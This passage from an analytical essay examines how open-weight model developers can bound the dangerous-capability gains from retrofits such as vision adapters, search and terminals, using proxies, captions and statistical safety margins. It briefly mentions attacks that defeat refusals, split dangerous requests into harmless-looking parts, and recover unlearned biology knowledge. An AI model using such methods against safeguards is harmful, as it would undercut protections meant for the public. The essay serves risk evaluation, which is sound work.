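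Product-safety law could be a sensible model for a list of foreseeable retrofits. Under the European Union's regulation, a product that meets the relevant European standards is presumed safe for the risks those standards cover, but authorities can still act if there is evidence that it is dangerous. The European Commission also describes the regulation's list of safety factors as non-exhaustive. Similarly, testing every retrofit on a list would be good evidence that a developer had taken reasonable care, but it wouldn't excuse the developer for failing to test an obvious one that isn't on the list.

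Outside evaluators could also choose one retrofit and reveal it only after the developer has registered its own list. This would raise the cost of testing but make it riskier for the developer to leave out an inconvenient retrofit.

Most of the model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of their proposed standards, so few developers could currently use a list to excuse weak testing. A short, imperfect list would give outsiders something specific to check, and a developer that left out web search or a terminal would at least have to explain why.

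## Upper-bound proxies and safety margins in place of building the retrofit

A developer can sometimes show that an upgrade won't make a model dangerous without building it. It can test something that should do at least as well as the upgraded model would, called an upper-bound proxy. If N is the shipped model, r a retrofit, P the proxy and T the danger threshold, the argument is

c(N + r) ≤ c(P) < T

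Evaluators can measure whether the proxy scores below the threshold, but they have to assume that the upgraded model would do no better than the proxy. The grounds for that assumption differ between proxies. A proxy score above the threshold is inconclusive, because the upgraded model might still score well below the threshold.

### Stronger models, existing products and siblings

The easiest proxy to find is a more capable closed model that already has the ability in question. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" to estimate what an attacker could get from a closed model by defeating its refusals or splitting a dangerous request into parts that look safe. The same model could also set an upper bound on the ability of an upgraded open model, provided the open model stayed weaker than o3 after the upgrade.

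That condition is getting harder to meet. The Next Web described leading open models as only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a good upgrade could close most of the gap. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had already slightly outscored o3 on one biology test. A much stronger closed model leaves a wider margin, but it is also more likely to exceed the threshold itself.

The proxy also needs the same tools as the upgraded model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology, but it treated ChatGPT Agent, which works with a browser and a terminal, as High. A developer that used o3 without those tools as a proxy for a model with them could have underestimated the risk.

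Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models relies on a moving target and lacked external oversight. The first criticism is fair if the ceiling is whichever model is best at the time, but a fixed danger threshold avoids the problem. The second is slightly overstated, since three outside reviewers commented on OpenAI's method, although none of them repeated the tests.

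An existing product built on a similar open model is a closer match. To estimate what browsing would add to DeepSeek R1, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research assistant. They had to infer from press coverage and posts by Perplexity's chief executive that it was R1 with browsing added, and they didn't know whether Perplexity had fine-tuned the model or only written software around it. Companies build such products for ordinary customers, so someone who cared only about biology might build a better one. The product's score is therefore an estimate of what browsing adds, not an upper bound.

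For image input, a developer may have a sibling model that it trained on images from the start. Adapters have usually performed worse than models whose vision and language parts were trained together, so the sibling is a reasonable upper bound if it is as large and as well trained as the text-only model, but it is often smaller. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues attached the same image encoder to text-only models of different sizes. The score on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, rose from 31.9% with a 4-billion-weight model to 45.3% with a 14-billion-weight one, and to about 57% with two models of more than 500 billion weights. A small sibling could therefore badly understate what image input would do for a large model.

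Even a sibling of equal size may not give an upper bound. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) suggests that learning to handle images can weaken a language model's reasoning. An adapter that leaves the language model unchanged avoids that loss, so the retrofitted model could do better than its sibling on questions that need a lot of reasoning but little image analysis.

### Captions in place of an image adapter

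A developer can also give the shipped model an idealised version of what the retrofit would supply. For image input, that means an expert's written description of each picture. Suppose the description, D, contains everything in the picture that bears on the question. The model then has the same knowledge and reasoning ability that it would have with an adapter, and it gets the information as text, the form it handles best. An adapter can lose detail from the picture but can't add any, so

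c(N + image adapter) ≤ c(N + D)

Models with built-in vision often make poor use of images when answering questions about them. *MME-Reasoning* reports that two text-only models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, scored 46.9 and 41.9 on a test of logical reasoning with images when given GPT-4o's descriptions instead of the images. Both beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, which was given the images. In *Multimodal Reasoning for Science* (2025), Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 60.2% of questions about mathematical diagrams, and 85.5% when it also had captions written by o3. In *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark on cultures around the world, image descriptions raised the score of the small model Molmo 2 8B from 5.0% to 30.1%. If models with built-in vision gain this much from text, a cheap adapter is unlikely to beat a good description.

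The ceiling fails if the description leaves something out. According to *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025), a 32-billion-weight model wrote longer and more comprehensive captions than a 3-billion-weight one, and training the small model to write captions made it capture more detail. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a text-only model passed 75% with captions from the larger of four captioning models. Having people check the descriptions doesn't remove the problem either. For ScienceArena's chemistry questions, a ceiling based on its checked descriptions would have been about 5 points too low.

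Developers can check for this by testing a model that accepts images on both the pictures and the same captions. If it does better with the pictures, the captions are missing something, and developers can add the difference to their estimate. They could also let the text-only model ask the expert follow-up questions. The expert might then give away part of the answer, which would make the ceiling too high, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

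The argument also assumes that the language model doesn't change. Many people who add image input retrain the language model along with the adapter, as LLaVA and InternVL3.5 did. A model trained on thousands of annotated laboratory photographs may learn how to recognize a failed experiment and how to fix it. Giving captions to the original model wouldn't reveal that new knowledge.

Training can make a large difference even if the language model stays frozen. Lee and colleagues connected the image encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion weights, and trained only a projector with about 50 million. They then trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of one visual task at a time. Accuracy at matching points between pictures rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, and eight other tasks improved by about 6 to 27 points. These are mostly gains in perception, and a complete description of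 the image would already have supplied the same information, so they don't show that training a projector can add new facts to a model. However, the visual information needed for some of these tasks, such as matching points, would be very hard to put into words.

Their results also show that building a retrofit can mislead a developer as easily as a proxy can. On questions with several images, GLM-5.2 scored 39.6% with the adapter and 37.8% without the pictures. When it was given the pictures, almost half of its responses contained no readable answer, apparently because the team had trained the adapter only on single images. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra gained 8.8 points from its adapter on the same questions. A developer that looked only at GLM-5.2's result would have concluded that image input adds almost nothing to such tasks.

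Using both methods makes sense because a working adapter gives a lower bound and good captions usually give an upper bound. If a quickly built adapter already takes the model over the threshold, a better one would only confirm the problem. Building a good adapter is expensive, and is worthwhile mainly when the threshold lies between the two scores.

### Documents in place of search

The equivalent for a search tool is to put the right document in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they tested filtered models. This assumes that no search would return anything more useful. The assumption is generous for a single question, since a real user still has to find the document. It is less safe for long tasks, where each result affects what to look for next. An evaluator who chooses five papers in advance may omit a sixth that matters only after an experiment fails.

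To approximate a longer context window, evaluators can give the model only the relevant passages. A perfect selection should be at least as useful as the whole text, because the model has less to sort through. This doesn't work when the relevant passages are too long for the model's existing context window.

A terminal has no good substitute of this kind, because nobody can write down in advance the result of every command a model might try. But connecting one is easy, so the developer might as well do it.

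### How large a safety margin has to be

If no proxy gives a low enough upper bound, the developer can require a gap between the shipped model's score and the danger threshold. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a "safety buffer" in 2023 and cited a simple version from Anthropic, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and the threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks. That rule is easy to apply, but it isn't based on an estimate of what any particular upgrade adds.

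A margin that is based on one needs two numbers, the expected gain and the uncertainty about it. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60%, and the developer expects a retrofit to add 8 points with a standard deviation of 5. If the possible gains follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the real one is below

8 + 1.645 · 5 ≈ 16 points

The developer should then release the model only if it scores below about 44%. Subtracting only the expected gain would allow any score below 52%, but a model at that limit would have an even chance of crossing the threshold.

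The table shows how the limit moves when one assumption changes.

| Change | Margin | Release only below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 points | 44% |
| 99% confidence instead of 95% | 20 points | 40% |
| Standard deviation of 10 instead of 5 | 24 points | 36% |
| Expected gain of 16 instead of 8 | 24 points | 36% |
| Shipped score also uncertain, by 4 points | 19 points | 41% |
| Ten teams build the retrofit and people use the best | 21 points | 39% |

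The last row assumes the ten teams' results are independent, which they wouldn't be if the teams copied each other. It still illustrates a problem particular to open models, which is that an average gain of 8 points isn't very reassuring if one team gains 20 and publishes its version.

A poor estimate can make a margin look much safer than it is. Suppose a model scores 43%, just inside the original limit, and the developer calculates that the retrofit has about a 4% chance of raising the score to 60%. If the expected gain is actually 16 points, the chance is 42%. If the developer has the expected gain right but the standard deviation is 10 points, the chance is 18%.

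Real data on gains is scarce. On MMMU-Pro, the adapters that Lee and colleagues trained added 14.5 points to GLM-5.2, 17.2 to Nemotron-3-Ultra and 21.0 to GLM-5.3, compared with the same models without the images. With an average of 17.6 points and a standard deviation of 3.3, the formula gives a margin of 23. But three results are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the usual correction raises the margin to about 29. With a threshold of 60%, the release limit would fall from 37% to 31%. Even the larger margin may be too small, because two of the three models share a base model and all three used the same image encoder. The test also used ordinary exam questions, so a developer would need separate estimates for biology and cyberattacks.

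The combined effect of several upgrades is even harder to estimate. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which tools added 3.3 points to a coding agent's score, middleware (software that manages the agent's steps) 2.2 and long-term memory 5.6, while a new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. The three gains sum to 11.1 points, which is a cautious estimate if each further addition helps less than the last, as Davidson and colleagues suspect, but too low if the additions depend on each other. For example, a model that controls laboratory equipment may gain little from a terminal or a camera alone but a lot from both.

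Developers say little about how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements. The company mentioned a safety buffer but didn't explain which enhancements it had considered or how it had forecast their effects. EU and US guidance calls for a margin but doesn't specify its size. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that risk estimates are more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, and that developers should reflect this when they report and use the estimates. In the calculation above, this added uncertainty means a larger margin for an open model even if the expected gain is the same.

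Large margins give developers a reason to test. If a pilot study halves the standard deviation from 10 points to 5 and leaves the expected gain at 8, the release limit rises from 36% to 44%. A developer whose model scores 40% could then release it, so the study might be worth far more than it costs. It wouldn't change the decision for a model that scores 15%, which is already below the 36% limit.

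### Has anyone checked a forecast?

No published study appears to have used a proxy to forecast what a retrofit would add to a released model, then checked the forecast against a retrofit built later. This is a serious gap in the case for proxies, because their value depends on real retrofits not exceeding the estimated upper bound.

Che and colleagues come closest in their work on models that had been made to forget dangerous biology. They borrowed the engineering principle of testing a structure under more stress than it should ever meet. They fine-tuned each of 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in two ways and used the better result as a cautious estimate of what attackers could recover through prompts alone. The estimate matched or exceeded the best of five such attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. When the UK AI Security Institute tried attacks that it had kept secret from the rest of the team,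 the estimate was still high enough for 60 versions.

That is encouraging, but the five failures are almost 8% of the total, more than the 5% that a 95% margin is supposed to allow. All 65 versions also came from one small model. Like the rest of the study, this result concerns knowledge a model already had rather than a new ability.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested forecasts against past results. It used release dates to predict how well future models would do on agent benchmarks. For two of the three benchmarks, the researchers used the same simple scaffold, with a command line, Python and a file editor. A developer of an open model needs to know how well that model will perform with new tools, which these forecasts don't address because they concern future models with familiar tools.

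The vision adapters allow a rough check after the fact. GLM-5.2 gained 14.5 points and GLM-5.3 gained 21, so a forecast based on the first gain would have been 6.5 points too low, even though the two share a base model and the team used the same training recipe. Slight differences in the test settings may explain part of the gap. Adding a 95% margin with a standard deviation of 5 points would have raised the forecast to almost 23 points, enough to cover the actual gain. A single case is weak evidence, but it shows why a margin should allow for more than the last measured gain.

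Better reporting would make such checks routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this standard, developers would state which scores would rule out a concern, how results change under other test conditions, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and how they expect performance to change in the near future. A developer that followed it could publish its expected gain from image input before release, and anyone with the weights could check the figure once a good adapter existed.

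### Re-testing after release

A developer could also publish the model and test upgrades as they appear. This avoids guessing, because evaluators test retrofits that people have built and want to use. It can also catch combinations that nobody foresaw.

For a closed model, re-testing can partly replace a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues note that developers may need smaller margins if they monitor how people enhance a model and can respond by restricting features or access. The developer of an open model has no such controls. If a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

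Re-testing is therefore mainly useful for the next release. If Z.AI ran its dangerous capability tests on GLM-5.2 with a good vision adapter, it would learn how large a safety margin to leave for image input in a later text-only model. It could also find out whether tests with captions would have predicted the result.

Even for that purpose, the results can arrive late. Lee and colleagues published their work on GLM-5.2 in October 2026, but the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, had been public since August. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't rely on outsiders to finish in time. It would have to set its own date for testing the strongest retrofits of the previous model and keep the larger margin until it had the results.
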